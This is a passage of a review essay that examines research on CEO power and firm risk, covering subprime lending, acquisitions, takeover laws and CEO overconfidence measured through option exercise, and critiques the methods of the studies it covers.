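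The models of project approval make this plausible. In the earlier example, a second screener blocked 70% of the bad projects that the first would have passed, but only 20% of the good ones. A competent board could therefore prevent many losses while blocking relatively few successes. However, the evidence is thin, because if half the chief executives were dominant and half the boards were powerful, independently of each other, only about 13 of the 51 companies would have had both.

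### Subprime lending and the 2007 crisis

Powerful chief executives may also all make the same mistake. *CEO power and firm risk* (Aldawsari, Choudhry and Luo, 2024) describes a 2012 study by Lewellyn and Muller-Kahle of subprime lenders, which lend to people with poor credit records. Lewellyn and Muller-Kahle found that lenders with more powerful chief executives took more risk. They argued that these executives had committed heavily to subprime mortgages and ignored the well-established view that such loans were likely to default.

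Averaging theory, which implies that some powerful chief executives should have lent far too much and others far too little, doesn't easily explain this result. Lending too much suggests overoptimism, and Aldawsari and colleagues point to psychological research in which power makes people attend more to rewards and less to threats. If many lenders make the same bet, performance may vary little across companies for years while the risk of a large loss builds up in all of them. When the loans fail, borrowers lose their homes and the lenders' own creditors lose money.

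The crash also makes the study harder to interpret. By 2012 it was clear that subprime lending had ended in disaster, but a lender could have made the same loans after a reasonable assessment and been unlucky. The finding that powerful chief executives made more of these loans is therefore stronger evidence of an appetite for risk than of poor judgement.

Aldawsari and colleagues ran a broader test on listed companies in the G7 countries from 2006 to 2021. They measured power by the CEO pay slice and risk by the standard deviation of a share's daily returns over a year. In their main model, based on 12,836 firm-years, companies whose CEOs had larger pay slices had more volatile shares, and nearly all the extra volatility was idiosyncratic. The link remained when they compared each company with itself over time, which Adams and colleagues had been unable to do.

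Aldawsari and colleagues conclude that a 1% rise in CEO power increases risk by about 10%, but their own figures imply a much smaller effect. They recorded the pay slice as a fraction, so their coefficient of 0.092 is the effect of going from a slice of 0% to 100%. Their reported averages also show that they added 0.1 to volatility before taking its logarithm. With both taken into account, a slice 10 percentage points larger raises daily volatility from the average of 3.5% to about 3.6%. Moving from a below-median to an above-median slice raises it to about 3.8%. They report that last increase as 2.4%, but it is closer to 9% after removing the added 0.1.

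The link between power and risk was about as strong in the financial crisis of 2007–2009 as in other years. Aldawsari and colleagues report that it disappeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, and suggest that powerful chief executives became cautious in a crisis unlike any they had seen. The evidence that the link disappeared is weak. Their pandemic sample had only 967 firm-years, and they found no statistically significant change in the link when they tested for one directly. In a comparison of similar companies, they report a t-statistic of 2.80 for the change, but the standard errors printed beside it give only 0.28. A t-statistic above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

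### Which companies drive the result, and how bad their worst days are

*Powerful CEOs and Firm Risk Dynamics During Crises* (Aldawsari, 2024), the doctoral thesis from which this study came, found the link in non-financial companies but not in financial ones. Aldawsari attributes its absence in financial companies to closer regulation. That fits the idea that power matters less where executives have less discretion, but the financial group had only 692 firm-years, too few to rule out a link.

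The estimated effect was 0.089 for both companies with low research spending and those with high research spending. It was statistically significant only for the low-spending group because that estimate was more precise, which doesn't support Aldawsari's further conclusion that low-spending companies drive the overall result. The effect was about twice as large in companies with poor growth prospects as in those with good ones. That gap could easily be due to chance, but if anything it is the opposite of what discretion theory predicts, since growing companies usually offer executives more choices.

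Aldawsari's thesis also examines tail risk, measured as the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days, about 13 days a year. That loss averaged 5.6%, and companies with larger pay slices had larger losses. Aldawsari makes the same mistake about units here, so the real effect is again modest. A slice 10 percentage points larger goes with an average loss of about 5.75%. Using instruments raised the estimate more than fivefold, much as it had for Adams and colleagues. One instrument, whether the chief executive was near retirement, barely predicted the pay slice. The instrumented estimate therefore depends on the other, the typical slice in the company's industry and country, which could be related to risk for many reasons that have nothing to do with one chief executive's power.

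One would expect any more volatile share to lose more on its worst days. In Aldawsari's data, a pay slice 10 points larger raises ordinary volatility by about 3.5% and losses on the worst days by about 2.7%, so the worst days are no worse than the extra volatility would suggest.

This may explain why another chapter of the thesis finds that companies with powerful chief executives have a lower risk of a share price crash. Measures of crash risk usually capture how lopsided returns are, meaning how much larger or more common sudden falls are than sudden rises. A share's returns can swing more widely than others' in both directions and still be less lopsided. A 5.6% fall in a day also doesn't bring most companies close to ruin, since shares can recover from such a fall within a week.

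## Evidence that powerful CEOs take less risk, and the problem of cause

Gong and colleagues studied 3,180 acquisitions that listed American companies outside the financial sector announced between 1996 and 2023. Investors reacted less strongly, whether favourably or unfavourably, when the buyer had a powerful chief executive. Averaging theory predicts more extreme results under powerful chief executives, and the effect should appear in acquisitions because they are among the biggest decisions a chief executive makes.

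The power index runs from 0 to 5. Chief executives get one point each for chairing the board, having held the post for about ten years or more, having a large board (around 11 directors or more), and having relatively few independent directors on it. They get the fifth point if their company scores high on the entrenchment index, which counts company rules that protect managers from takeovers and shareholder votes.

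Like Adams and colleagues, Gong and colleagues measured the size of the unexplained share return, here over the five days around each announcement. The average reaction was about 5 percentage points. Each extra point on the power scale went with a reaction 0.22 percentage points smaller, after allowing for the size of the deal and the buyer's size, age and industry. The typical reaction would therefore be about 1.1 percentage points smaller at the top of the scale than at the bottom, a difference of a little over a fifth of the average.

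Gong and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that powerful chief executives mainly pass up deals that might have brought large gains. A one-standard-deviation increase in power went with gains 5.7% smaller and losses 5.1% smaller, and the gap between the two could easily be due to chance. When they calculated the power index another way, the effect on losses was larger than the effect on gains.

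### How solid the acquisition result is

The pattern appears only after adjusting for other differences between deals. Without adjustment, the standard deviation of returns was 7.2 points for the least powerful chief executives, 7.7 for the most powerful, and slightly lower for those who scored 3 or 4. Gong and colleagues suggest that mixing deals from different years hides the effect, because chief executives lost power over the period while reactions became more extreme. The average index fell from 2.2 before 2007 to 1.5 after 2016. Kurtosis, which is higher when more of the spread comes from a few extreme cases, rose from 4.3 to 5.4. But much else changed in those years, and kurtosis was highest (6.1) for the most powerful chief executives.

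The index also counts a large board as a sign of CEO power. But Cheng found steadier results at companies with larger boards, and attributes them to greater compromise on those boards. Some of the narrowing that Gong and colleagues attribute to powerful chief executives may therefore be an effect of board size.

The result may also partly reflect powerful chief executives working at steadier companies, because the controls listed for the main test do not include the share's ordinary volatility. A share that typically moves 2.5% a day for reasons specific to the company will have a five-day standard deviation of about 5.6% even if the company announces nothing. The sample contains only announced deals, so it cannot show whether powerful chief executives turned down risky ones.

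To test for cause, Gong and colleagues used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law that tightened the rules on auditing and financial reporting. If the Act weakened powerful chief executives, reactions to their deals should have grown relative to reactions to other deals. They did, by about 1.6 points, but this estimate is only marginally significant and exceeds the 1.1-point effect of moving across the entire power scale. The yearly estimates also look more like an unusual 2002 than a lasting effect of the law. Relative to 2002, the difference between the two groups was 2.8 points higher in 2000, before the Act, and 2.6 points higher in 2005. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they still need an instrument to strengthen their causal claim.

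They also found that buyers with powerful chief executives had better average profits and share returns after the deal, and that both varied less. However, they measured variation in profits by the absolute value of return on assets, so a company that earns a steady 10% looks more variable than one that swings between −5% and 5%.

### Less debt and less research

Powerful chief executives also seem to borrow less. *CEO power and R&D investment* (Naaman and Sun, 2021) cites a 2012 study by Jiraporn and colleagues that linked greater CEO power to lower debt. Caution could explain this, but so could a dislike of supervision, because debt commits a company to regular payments and gives lenders a reason to watch its managers.

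Lower debt makes shares less volatile even if the business doesn't change. Suppose a business is worth $100 million and its value typically moves by 20%, or $20 million, a year. If it owes $40 million, the shares are worth $60 million and move by about 33%. If it owes $20 million, they are worth $80 million and move by 25%. Some studies suggest that companies with powerful chief executives borrow less and still have more volatile shares. If so, their businesses must also be more volatile, and by a larger percentage than their shares.

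Naaman and Sun's own study covers research spending in 28,825 firm-years from 1994 to 2017. Companies spent an average of 3.0% of their assets on research, though at least half of the firm-years had no recorded research spending. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's pay slice (11.6 percentage points) went with about 9% less research spending relative to assets and 13% less per employee. Companies also spent less if the chief executive chaired the board.

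The effect was only about a third as large when Naaman and Sun looked at changes from one year to the next, and it disappeared for spending per employee. Their main estimate is also hard to interpret because one of the controls measures abnormal spending on advertising, overheads and research, so the test holds constant part of the research spending it is supposed to explain.

They conclude that the link is strongest at companies with weak corporate governance. But according to their description of the coding, the extra effect appears at companies with low entrenchment scores, which they regard as better governed. Either the description contains a mistake or the conclusion is reversed.

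Wang, Verousis and Zhang (2025), in *Market value of R&D, patents, and CEO characteristics*, report that CEO power increases research intensity, which contradicts Naaman and Sun's finding on research spending. They also report that investors value a company's accumulated research more highly when its chief executive is powerful. This second finding is compatible with Naaman and Sun's results, because a chief executive who chose projects well could still produce more value from a smaller research budget.

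### Banks and French companies

Most of the risk studies that Brahma and Economou reviewed found that CEO power increases risk-taking. Pathan's 2009 study of large American banks is one of the few exceptions. Banks whose chief executives had more control over board decisions took less risk, while banks with boards that strongly represented shareholders took more.

This makes sense given how banks raise money. Insured depositors have little reason to demand higher interest from a risky bank, so shareholders can gain from gambles whose losses fall partly on others. A chief executive whose career and wealth are tied to the bank may prefer to avoid such gambles. In that case, a board that restrains the chief executive on the shareholders' behalf could increase the risk to deposit insurers and taxpayers.

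Altunbaş, Thornton and Uymaz, in *CEO power and bank risk*, found the reverse in data on 908 listed American banks up to 2015. They measured power by the chief executive's tenure and by how many other chief executives he or she knew through work, education or social activities. Banks with long-serving, well-connected chief executives were more sensitive to market movements and more exposed on the stock market's worst days.

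Their remaining measure is the Z-score, which is a bank's capital plus its average return, both as percentages of assets, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A bank with capital of 8%, an average return of 1% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points scores 6. Its return would have to fall six standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital, so a higher score means a safer bank. Altunbaş and colleagues report that banks with more powerful CEOs have higher scores, but they interpret this as more risk. They may have reversed the scale without saying so, since they also report that well-capitalised banks take less risk.

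A bank's financial health may explain some of the disagreement. *The effect of CEO power on bank risk* (2019) found that American banks were more likely to take risks if they had both a powerful chief executive and a relatively weak balance sheet. Shareholders in a bank close to failure have little left to lose, and a successful gamble may save it.

Di Miceli da Silveira and Barros (2012), in *Concentration of Power and Corporate Performance Variability*, studied 204 French companies. Because titles do not always show who really leads a company, they first determined whether it was the chair or the chief executive. They then assessed that person's power from personal attributes and from the board's make-up and workings. Companies with more powerful leaders had less volatile performance, and the effect of power was no greater in industries where managers have wide discretion.

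Di Miceli da Silveira and Barros suggest that French business leaders may be cautious because they often have much of their wealth in one company and want to preserve it. They also suggest that investors may find a company's strategy easier to predict when one person is clearly in charge. A dominant leader could then steady the share price while taking as much risk as other leaders.

### Managers protected from takeovers

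All these studies compare companies that ended up with powerful chief executives to companies that did not. State takeover laws offer something closer to an experiment. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many American states passed laws that made it harder to buy a company and merge with it against its board's wishes. A company comes under the law of the state where it is incorporated, which is often not where it operates. Researchers can therefore compare two companies in the same industry and place, only one of which gained protection.

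Bertrand and Mullainathan used this comparison in their "quiet life" study of plant closures and openings. They also found that wages rose and productivity fell at protected companies. Greater prudence among protected managers would not obviously have lowered productivity on its own.

Gormley and Matsa looked at risk directly. After a state adopted such a law, the companies it covered had less volatile shares and held more cash than unaffected companies in the same state and industry. They also made over a quarter more acquisitions in other lines of business. They tended to buy steady businesses that produced more cash than they needed, and the buyer's share price typically fell when the deal was announced.

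These acquisitions were most common at companies at greater risk of financial distress, whose managers owned more of the shares, or whose chief executives were younger. Such managers have the most to gain from safety, because a takeover law does not protect anyone from bankruptcy and a young chief executive whose company collapses may lose decades of future earnings. Gormley and Matsa conclude that protected managers reduce risk in ways that destroy value for shareholders. The companies' results became less variable and worse on average, whereas Gong and colleagues associate powerful chief executives with less variable and better results.

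Karpoff and Wittry have criticised the use of these laws as experiments. How much protection a new law gave depended on the state's other takeover laws, on court decisions and on the defences a company already had. One such defence, the "poison pill", lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a bidder's stake passes a set limit. Where courts allowed it, a new law may have added little protection. Some companies also helped get the laws passed. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for these complications in nine earlier studies, each of a different outcome, the conclusions changed substantially.

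These problems can bias the results in different directions. Counting a company as newly protected when it was already safe from takeover will usually make a real effect look smaller. But if companies that already wanted to take less risk lobbied for protection, the laws could appear to cause caution that would have happened anyway. The takeover-law studies are still the best evidence that job security makes managers more cautious, although they deserve less confidence than a true experiment would.

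### Why the findings conflict

Researchers who disagree about CEO power are often measuring different things. Adams and colleagues found the largest effect on volatility for founders, but Gong and colleagues' index does not count founder status. *CEO Power and Acquisition Performance* (Wang, 2022) combined 85 studies of how well buyers performed after acquisitions. Buyers did better on average when the chief executive owned more shares or had served longer, and worse when he or she also chaired the board. These results concern performance rather than risk, but they suggest that an index can add together items with opposite effects.

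The choice of measure can't explain every conflict between studies. Di Miceli da Silveira and Barros report that neither Cheng nor Bebchuk and colleagues could confirm the 2005 finding with similar methods, and that Bebchuk and colleagues found that dominant chief executives avoided company-specific volatility. Yet Aldawsari and colleagues later linked the pay slice, a measure Bebchuk and colleagues developed, to more volatile shares. Bebchuk's and Aldawsari's studies cover different years and countries, and Aldawsari's found only a modest effect, so the true link may be so small that whether it appears positive or negative depends on the sample.

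Gong and colleagues think that the type of decision matters. A chief executive might reject risky deals, because their failure would be obvious, but impose unusual views on products, prices and hiring. Outsiders rarely see those decisions, but they also move the share price. Gong and colleagues and Adams and colleagues could then both be right. To test this, a study would need to examine the same chief executives' acquisitions and everyday decisions, using the same measure of power for both.

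Job security and influence over decisions may also have different effects. Takeover laws made it harder for outsiders to remove managers but did not directly change the chief executive's influence inside the company. A chief executive who gains only security has less reason to take risks for shareholders, while one who gains influence can act on their own judgement, even when it is mistaken. Most measures of power combine the two. For example, a chief executive who chairs the board is likely to have more of both.

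But security doesn't always make chief executives cautious. Founders are among the most secure, and Adams and colleagues found that founders' companies had the most volatile shares. A simpler explanation, that power lets chief executives do what they already want to do, fits more of the evidence. Hired managers often want to protect their careers, while people who start companies have usually shown that they can tolerate risk. If this explanation is right, the average effect of power depends heavily on who holds it.

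### Uncertainty can affect who holds power

*Powerful CEOs in uncertain times* (Zheng, 2022) covers 32,033 firm-years at American companies from 1999 to 2020, in which boards dismissed 900 chief executives. As an industry became more uncertain, chief executives who also chaired the board became less likely to be dismissed, relative to those who did not. Volatile conditions may therefore keep powerful chief executives in place, in which case power and volatility would be correlated even if power had no effect on risk. Comparing companies only within the same industry and year would remove much of this problem, because Zheng measured uncertainty for whole industries.

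Powerful chief executives might keep their jobs because they can resist dismissal or because boards think them useful in a crisis. Zheng favours the second explanation because, in uncertain times, these executives' companies performed at least as well as others and their pay advantage did not grow. During the stock market crash between 20 February and 20 March 2020, companies with powerful chief executives had share returns 2.8 percentage points higher than others. Zheng found no such gap in the same weeks of 2019.

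No board could have chosen its chief executive in anticipation of the pandemic, so the crash cannot have caused the differences in power. This supports the claim that companies with powerful chief executives coped better with the shock. But power may not have been the reason, because these companies may have differed in other ways that mattered in March 2020, such as size or cash holdings.

### Whether chief executives matter beyond chance

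A chief executive's power can affect a company's results only if chief executives themselves affect results. Researchers have tried to measure their effect by calculating how much of the variation in company performance is associated with changes of chief executive, after allowing for the year, the industry and the company. In 2014 Markus Fitza argued that researchers using this method credit chief executives with a great deal of variation that is due to chance.

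Suppose profits are pure luck and every chief executive serves for five years. Some will have luckier terms than others, and the differences between their average profits will account for about 20% of the variance in yearly profits. A researcher who credited these differences to the chief executives would report a 20% "CEO effect" when the true effect was zero. Shorter typical tenures make this error larger.

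Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied that the effect is much larger than chance. They used multilevel models, which estimate how much the averages would differ by luck alone and count only the excess. If differences between chief executives' averages in the example above accounted for 30% of the variance instead of 20%, the true effect would be 12.5%, and luck would explain the rest of the 30%. Fitza's objection therefore applies to methods that ignore luck, and does not show that chief executives are unimportant.

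A later study by Arturo Bris and Maryam Zargari, *A Bullshit Job?*, covered 3,692 chief executives at 2,103 companies worldwide. According to the governance magazine Board Agenda, they found that chief executives explained about 2% of the variability in share returns, while global changes explained 11%, national changes 4% and industry changes 1%.

However, share returns can understate how much a chief executive contributes. If investors already know that a chief executive is excellent, the share price will reflect it, and shareholders who buy at that price will earn only an ordinary return. A chief executive could therefore raise profits for years with little effect on returns after the first few months.

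Researchers also can't learn much about variability from a small CEO effect. Companies A and B in the earlier example had the same average profit, so this method would show no difference between their chief executives, even if B's chief executive had caused all of its much wider swings. To detect erratic leadership, researchers need to measure how much results vary under each chief executive, as Adams and colleagues did when they looked at each company's volatility over time.

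### Sudden deaths and illness

Boards often replace chief executives because results are bad, which makes it hard to tell what effect the change had. Sudden deaths avoid this problem because their timing is unrelated to the company's performance. Zheng describes a 2020 study by Graham and colleagues, which found that stock returns after such deaths were higher when the chief executive had been powerful, meaning a founder, a board chair or someone with a long tenure.

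Investors evidently thought that losing a powerful chief executive was better news, or less bad news, than losing a weaker one. They may have expected a better successor, or a sale that the chief executive had been blocking. Their reaction reflects what they expected at the time, which may not be what happened later.

Another 2020 study that Zheng describes, by Bennedsen and colleagues, gives a different impression. It found that company performance fell after long-serving chief executives went into hospital, while the hospitalisation of newer ones had no significant effect. The two findings are compatible, because a company may struggle while the person who makes all its decisions is ill and still gain from replacing that person permanently.

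Chief executives' deaths and hospital stays are good evidence that the individual in charge affects a company's value or profits. They are weaker evidence about power, because a death removes the chief executive's skill, contacts and tastes along with their authority. This evidence is also about average results, so it doesn't show whether powerful chief executives make results more variable. The sudden death of another executive on the board would be a better test of power, because it could leave the same chief executive running the same company as the only insider on the board.

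### How risk-takers reach the top

The way companies choose chief executives may favour people who take risks. Suppose ten managers compete for promotion. Five are cautious and always earn 6% for their divisions. The other five are bold, and each has an even chance of earning 0% or 12%. Both kinds average 6%, but the best result will come from a bold manager unless all five fail, a 1 in 32 chance. A board that promotes whoever has the best record will therefore choose a risk-taker about 97% of the time.

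Rau, Wu and Ieong (2025), in *Toxic Biases in CEO Selection*, looked for this kind of selection using managers' exposure to pollution before birth. They treat this exposure as an influence on attitudes to risk that neither the manager nor a later employer chose. Companies were disproportionately likely to promote exposed managers to chief executive from within. Before these promotions, the companies had expanded capacity and stretched their working capital (the money that pays for day-to-day operations). Both changes reversed afterwards, which suggests that the managers had looked impressive partly because of risks that could not last.

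Exposed managers who became chief executives led companies with more debt, more volatile results and more acquisitions in unrelated businesses. Investors reacted worse to their deals, and their companies had a lower return on assets, so in this case greater variability and worse average results occurred together. A policy such as buying unrelated businesses is not a reliable sign of caution or boldness, because Gormley and Matsa found that cautious managers also bought companies in other industries to reduce risk.

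People born in polluted places may differ in many other ways, including their parents' income and their schooling. Rau and colleagues controlled for social and economic conditions at birth and for current pollution around the company. They also used instrumental variables, including the party of the state's governor during the pregnancy. The governor's party could affect pollution, but it could also affect healthcare and other conditions in early life, so using it does not completely rule out other explanations.

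Their most useful evidence comes from exposed chief executives who died suddenly. The effects on their companies reversed after the deaths. If the companies' circumstances had caused the risky policies, those policies should have continued under the next chief executive. The reversal supports the claim that a chief executive's attitude to risk changes what a company does, though boards may also have picked unusually cautious successors after a turbulent period.

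None of this requires the chief executive to have unusual power. But a board may reward a manager whose gambles have paid off with the position of chair, a larger share of executive pay and more freedom to make decisions. Powerful chief executives would then run riskier companies even if the extra power had no effect on their decisions.

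## CEO overconfidence and its measured effects

Overconfident chief executives systematically overestimate their own judgement or the returns on their own projects. A manager who reaches the top after a run of successful gambles, for example, may attribute the results to skill. Unlike a risk-taker, who goes ahead with a project knowing it may well fail, an overconfident chief executive goes ahead because failure seems unlikely. Hubris and narcissism are related traits, but researchers define and measure them differently.

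### Overestimating returns and being too certain

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for at least two errors. Suppose a new factory will earn 8% a year on average, with a 90% chance of a return between −2% and 18%. An executive who expects 15% is overestimating the return. Another may correctly expect 8% but be 90% sure the return will fall between 6% and 10%, a range that is far too narrow. The first executive will approve too many factories, which will lower average returns. The second may approve the right number but keep too little cash for a bad year.

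*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate 2004, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2005) studies the first error. Malmendier and Tate draw on experiments in which people rate themselves as better than average, take credit for successes and blame failures on bad luck. People do this most when they feel in control, are committed to a good outcome and have performance that is hard to compare with other people's. All three conditions apply to a chief executive who has personally chosen an investment. Malmendier and Tate leave out optimism about things executives don't control, such as economic growth.

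### Reading beliefs from stock options

Chief executives rarely admit to overrating themselves, so Malmendier and Tate studied how executives handled their own money. An executive stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Most options last ten years, and executives can normally use ("exercise") all of them after about four. An option is 50% "in the money" if the share price is 50% above the fixed price.

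Ordinary investors have little reason to exercise an option early, because they can spread their money across many companies and the right to wait has value. Chief executives, however, cannot sell their options and are not allowed to offset the risk by betting against their own company's shares. Their pay and future job prospects also depend on that company. A chief executive who dislikes risk should therefore exercise the options once the share price has risen far enough, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere.

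Suppose a chief executive has $1.2 million in savings and options to buy 100,000 shares at $30. The shares trade at $54, so the options are 80% in the money. Exercising them brings in $2.4 million, for a total wealth of $3.6 million. Over the next year, the share price is equally likely to rise to $72 or fall to $36. An executive who waits will end up with either $5.4 million or $1.8 million.

Waiting also gives $3.6 million on average, but with much more risk. Malmendier and Tate assume a standard degree of risk aversion, at which the value a person places on wealth W is proportional to −1/W². To such a person, waiting is worth no more than a guaranteed $2.4 million. Holding the options makes sense only if the executive thinks the chance of a rise is at least 84%, when it is really 50%.

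This works only if the options are deep in the money. If the shares traded at $33 and could go to $44 or $22, exercising would bring in only $0.3 million, while waiting would bring in $1.4 million or nothing. The same cautious executive should then wait, because waiting risks at most $0.3 million.

Malmendier and Tate used calculations by Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy to set the threshold at 67% in the money in an option's fifth year. This suits an executive with about two-thirds of their wealth in the company, while the threshold for one with half would be 100%. Because Malmendier and Tate could not observe each executive's wealth or attitude to risk, they applied one threshold to everyone and checked that their results held for thresholds between 50% and 150%. They also used two other measures.

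| Measure | Who counts as overconfident | Number of CEOs |
|---|---|---|
| Holder 67 | Held options past the 67% threshold in their fifth year, at least twice | 58 of 113 |
| Longholder | Ever held an option until its final year | 85 of 661 |
| Net Buyer | Bought company shares in more years than they sold, over their first five years in the data | 97 of 158 |

More than half of the eligible chief executives count as overconfident on the first and third measures. Either overconfidence is normal at the top of large companies or these measures include many people who are not overconfident. The Longholder measure includes only 13%, and the behaviour of this group is harder to explain as prudence. The median option still unexercised in its final year was 253% in the money, so the share price had more than tripled since the grant.

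Malmendier and Tate argue that their measures do not capture excessive certainty, because someone who expects the share price to move little sees less value in keeping an option. That argument is weaker for options deep in the money, where the main reason to exercise is fear of a fall. If the executive in the example wrongly believed that the $54 share could move only 10% either way, a 61% chance of a rise would be enough to justify waiting. Late exercise may therefore reflect both errors.

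### Press descriptions as a second measure

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, published in 2008, Malmendier and Tate (2007) added a measure of confidence that does not depend on executives' personal finances. They searched five business publications, including *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist*, for articles describing each chief executive. They compared the number of articles that used "confident", "optimistic" or related words with the number that used words such as "cautious", "conservative", "steady" or "frugal", or that denied the executive was confident. They classified a chief executive as confident if the first number was larger over all earlier years in the data.

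This measure is crude. Chief executives appeared in about nine articles a year on average, but fewer than one article in ten per year called them confident, and the same was true of "optimistic". In 55% of the "confident" articles, the executive was the one expressing confidence, often while announcing results, which may be part of the job. The measure correlates at only 0.1 with Longholder and 0.05 with Holder 67. Both correlations are statistically significant, but the press and option measures mostly classify different people as overconfident.

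The two measures are useful together because they have different weaknesses. Tax planning might explain why an executive holds options, but it would not lead a reporter to call that executive optimistic. A rising share price or a bold takeover may impress reporters, so Malmendier and Tate used only articles published before an executive's first acquisition and checked that past share returns did not explain the results.

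### Investment that follows available cash

In Malmendier and Tate's 2004 model, a company should keep investing until the last dollar earns back exactly one dollar, ignoring interest. An overconfident chief executive thinks returns are a fraction Δ higher than they are, and so wants to keep going until

true return on the last dollar = 1 / (1 + Δ)

A chief executive who overestimates returns by 25% (Δ = 0.25) wants to keep investing until the last dollar earns back only 80 cents. If investing I million dollars returns 20√I million, the best amount to invest is $100 million, but this chief executive wants to invest $156 million.

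The company may spend less than that if it is short of cash. An overconfident chief executive also thinks investors undervalue the company, and so dislikes raising money by selling new shares. If the company has only $120 million in cash and safe borrowing capacity, investment may stop there. Another $10 million of cash would then go into projects that return about $9 million. A chief executive with accurate beliefs would invest $100 million in either case. A shortage of cash therefore protects shareholders from some of the overinvestment, though a chief executive who overrates the existing business even more than the new projects may invest too little.

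Malmendier and Tate tested this with data on large American companies from 1980 to 1994. Their Holder 67 sample had 1,058 firm-years in which the chief executive could have held options past the threshold. Each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with 23 cents more investment under overconfident chief executives than under others. The difference fell to 17 cents when they allowed the link between cash flow and investment to vary by industry. The other two measures gave results in the same direction.

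In the model, the effect should be largest in companies that would have to sell shares to raise more money. Malmendier and Tate divided companies into fifths by how much they depended on the stock market for funds. In the most dependent fifth, overconfidence raised investment by 50 cents for each extra dollar of cash flow, but it had no statistically significant effect in the other four. These tests do not measure whether the extra investment was profitable. Strong cash flow can also indicate good investment opportunities, which the ratio of market to book value measures only roughly.

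### More acquisitions and worse reactions

Acquisitions allow a more direct test, because investors react to each one. Malmendier and Tate's later study covers 394 large American companies over the same years. It uses a stricter version of Longholder, which requires the option to be at least 40% in the money at the start of its final year. Overconfident chief executives completed at least one sizeable acquisition in 108 of 662 firm-years (16.3%), compared with 343 of 3,249 (10.6%) for other chief executives.

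Malmendier and Tate report this difference as 65% higher odds of an acquisition. Odds divide the number of years with an acquisition by the number without one, so the gap looks larger in odds than in probabilities. The probability of an acquisition was about 55% higher, a difference of just under 6 percentage points.

The same pattern appears within single companies. At Colgate-Palmolive, Keith Crane never held an option until it expired and made no acquisitions in four years. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some options until their final year and made four acquisitions in eleven years. Malmendier and Tate still found the pattern when they used only differences within companies, so no fixed feature of a company can explain it.

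The press measure gives a result in the same direction. Chief executives whom the press had described as confident had 1.8 times the odds of making a first acquisition in any given year, or 2.5 times after allowing for their age, education and job titles. Only the second figure is significant at the 5% level. A companion article, *Does Overconfidence Affect Corporate Investment?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005), also relates press portrayals to investment decisions.

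The buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% relative to the market over the three days around an acquisition announcement if the chief executive was overconfident, and by 0.12% if not. After controlling for how the company paid, whether the two businesses were related and other differences, the gap grew from 0.78 to about 1.1 percentage points, or roughly $110 million per deal for a company worth $10 billion. Overconfident executives made up only 10.8% of the chief executives in the sample, but their acquisitions cost shareholders $2.15 billion, about half of the total loss.

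Some of this money may have gone to other investors. If a buyer overpays by $100 million, the target's shareholders receive the extra $100 million, and an investor who owns shares in both companies loses little. The evidence therefore shows worse results for the buyer's shareholders, but not necessarily for shareholders as a whole, and it does not cover employees or customers.

Malmendier and Tate also expected the effect to be strongest in companies with plenty of cash and for acquisitions outside the buyer's own industry. Overconfidence was associated with 1.97 times the odds of an acquisition in cash-rich companies and 1.55 times in others. It was associated with 2.54 times the odds of an acquisition outside the buyer's industry and 1.66 times the odds of one inside it. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant, so the data do not show that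 either condition matters.

The timing of acquisitions may matter too. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) looks at acquisition waves, periods in which many companies in an industry buy others at once. It finds that overconfident chief executives moved earlier in these waves and earned higher returns on their acquisitions as a result. Those who had already made large acquisitions in related businesses moved earlier still and earned even higher returns. A company that waits to be sure may find that rivals have bought the best targets, so a bias towards acting can raise returns when speed matters. Malmendier and Tate's figures average over deals made inside and outside waves, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

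### Other reasons for holding options

Holding on to options is evidence of overconfidence only if other reasons for doing so can be ruled out. The most obvious is inside information. A chief executive who knows that good news is coming should hold the options, and might also have sound reasons to invest or buy another company.

The first of Malmendier and Tate's three arguments against this is that the same chief executives exercise late repeatedly, which temporary good news would not explain. Chief executives who had not previously held an option past the 67% threshold went on to do so 32% of the time, compared with 64% for those who had done it once and 73% for those who had done it twice. This pattern also fits some explanations other than overconfidence. For example, a very rich chief executive could afford to hold options every time.

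Their second argument is that late exercisers did not profit from waiting. In the 2004 paper, however, holding options past the threshold returned an average of 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points a year more than exercising them and buying an S&P 500 fund. Malmendier and Tate describe the difference as statistically insignificant, but that depends on whether one treats the 182 option grants as independent, which gives a t-statistic of about 2.4 for the lower figure, or the 86 executives, which gives about 1.7. The gain still looks small for the risk. The executive in the earlier example would need to expect the share price to rise by 23% in a year. With the broader definition in the later study, the average difference was only about half a percentage point.

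The third argument is the most convincing. If inside information explained the results, they should disappear among executives who lost money by waiting to exercise their options. Malmendier and Tate found that investment followed cash just as closely among these executives as among late exercisers in general. In the acquisition study, the link was significant only for executives who would have done better to exercise earlier, though the difference between them and those who gained by waiting could be due to chance.

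Chief executives might also hold options to signal good prospects to investors, or because the board presses them to. If the signal worked, investors should react better to these executives' acquisitions than to other acquisitions, but they reacted worse. The reaction was worse still, at −1.6%, for acquisitions made after an executive had held an option to expiry, when that option could no longer serve as a signal.

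Risk tolerance is harder to rule out as an explanation. Malmendier and Tate argue that a chief executive who did not mind risk would still choose acquisitions that were good on average, so investors would have no reason to mark the shares down. Such a person would also have no special reluctance to pay with new shares. Chief executives who exercised their options late, however, tended to prefer cash, especially when their company's shares were priced low relative to its industry. Both points support overconfidence as the explanation. But the chief executives whom Rau and colleagues linked to a taste for risk also made acquisitions that investors disliked, often in unrelated businesses. Bad acquisitions alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a chief executive misjudges risk or enjoys it.

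Simpler explanations fit the evidence less well. Postponing a tax bill can explain why chief executives exercise options late, but not why they buy other companies. Late exercisers were not just slow to deal with their finances either, since more than 68% of Longholders made other trades in their own company holdings in the two years before the option's final year. An empire-builder who knows that an acquisition will hurt shareholders should want to cash in options as soon as possible, whereas overconfident chief executives keep their money in the company because they think the acquisition will help. Paying overconfident chief executives in shares will therefore not correct the mistake.

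### Patents and innovation

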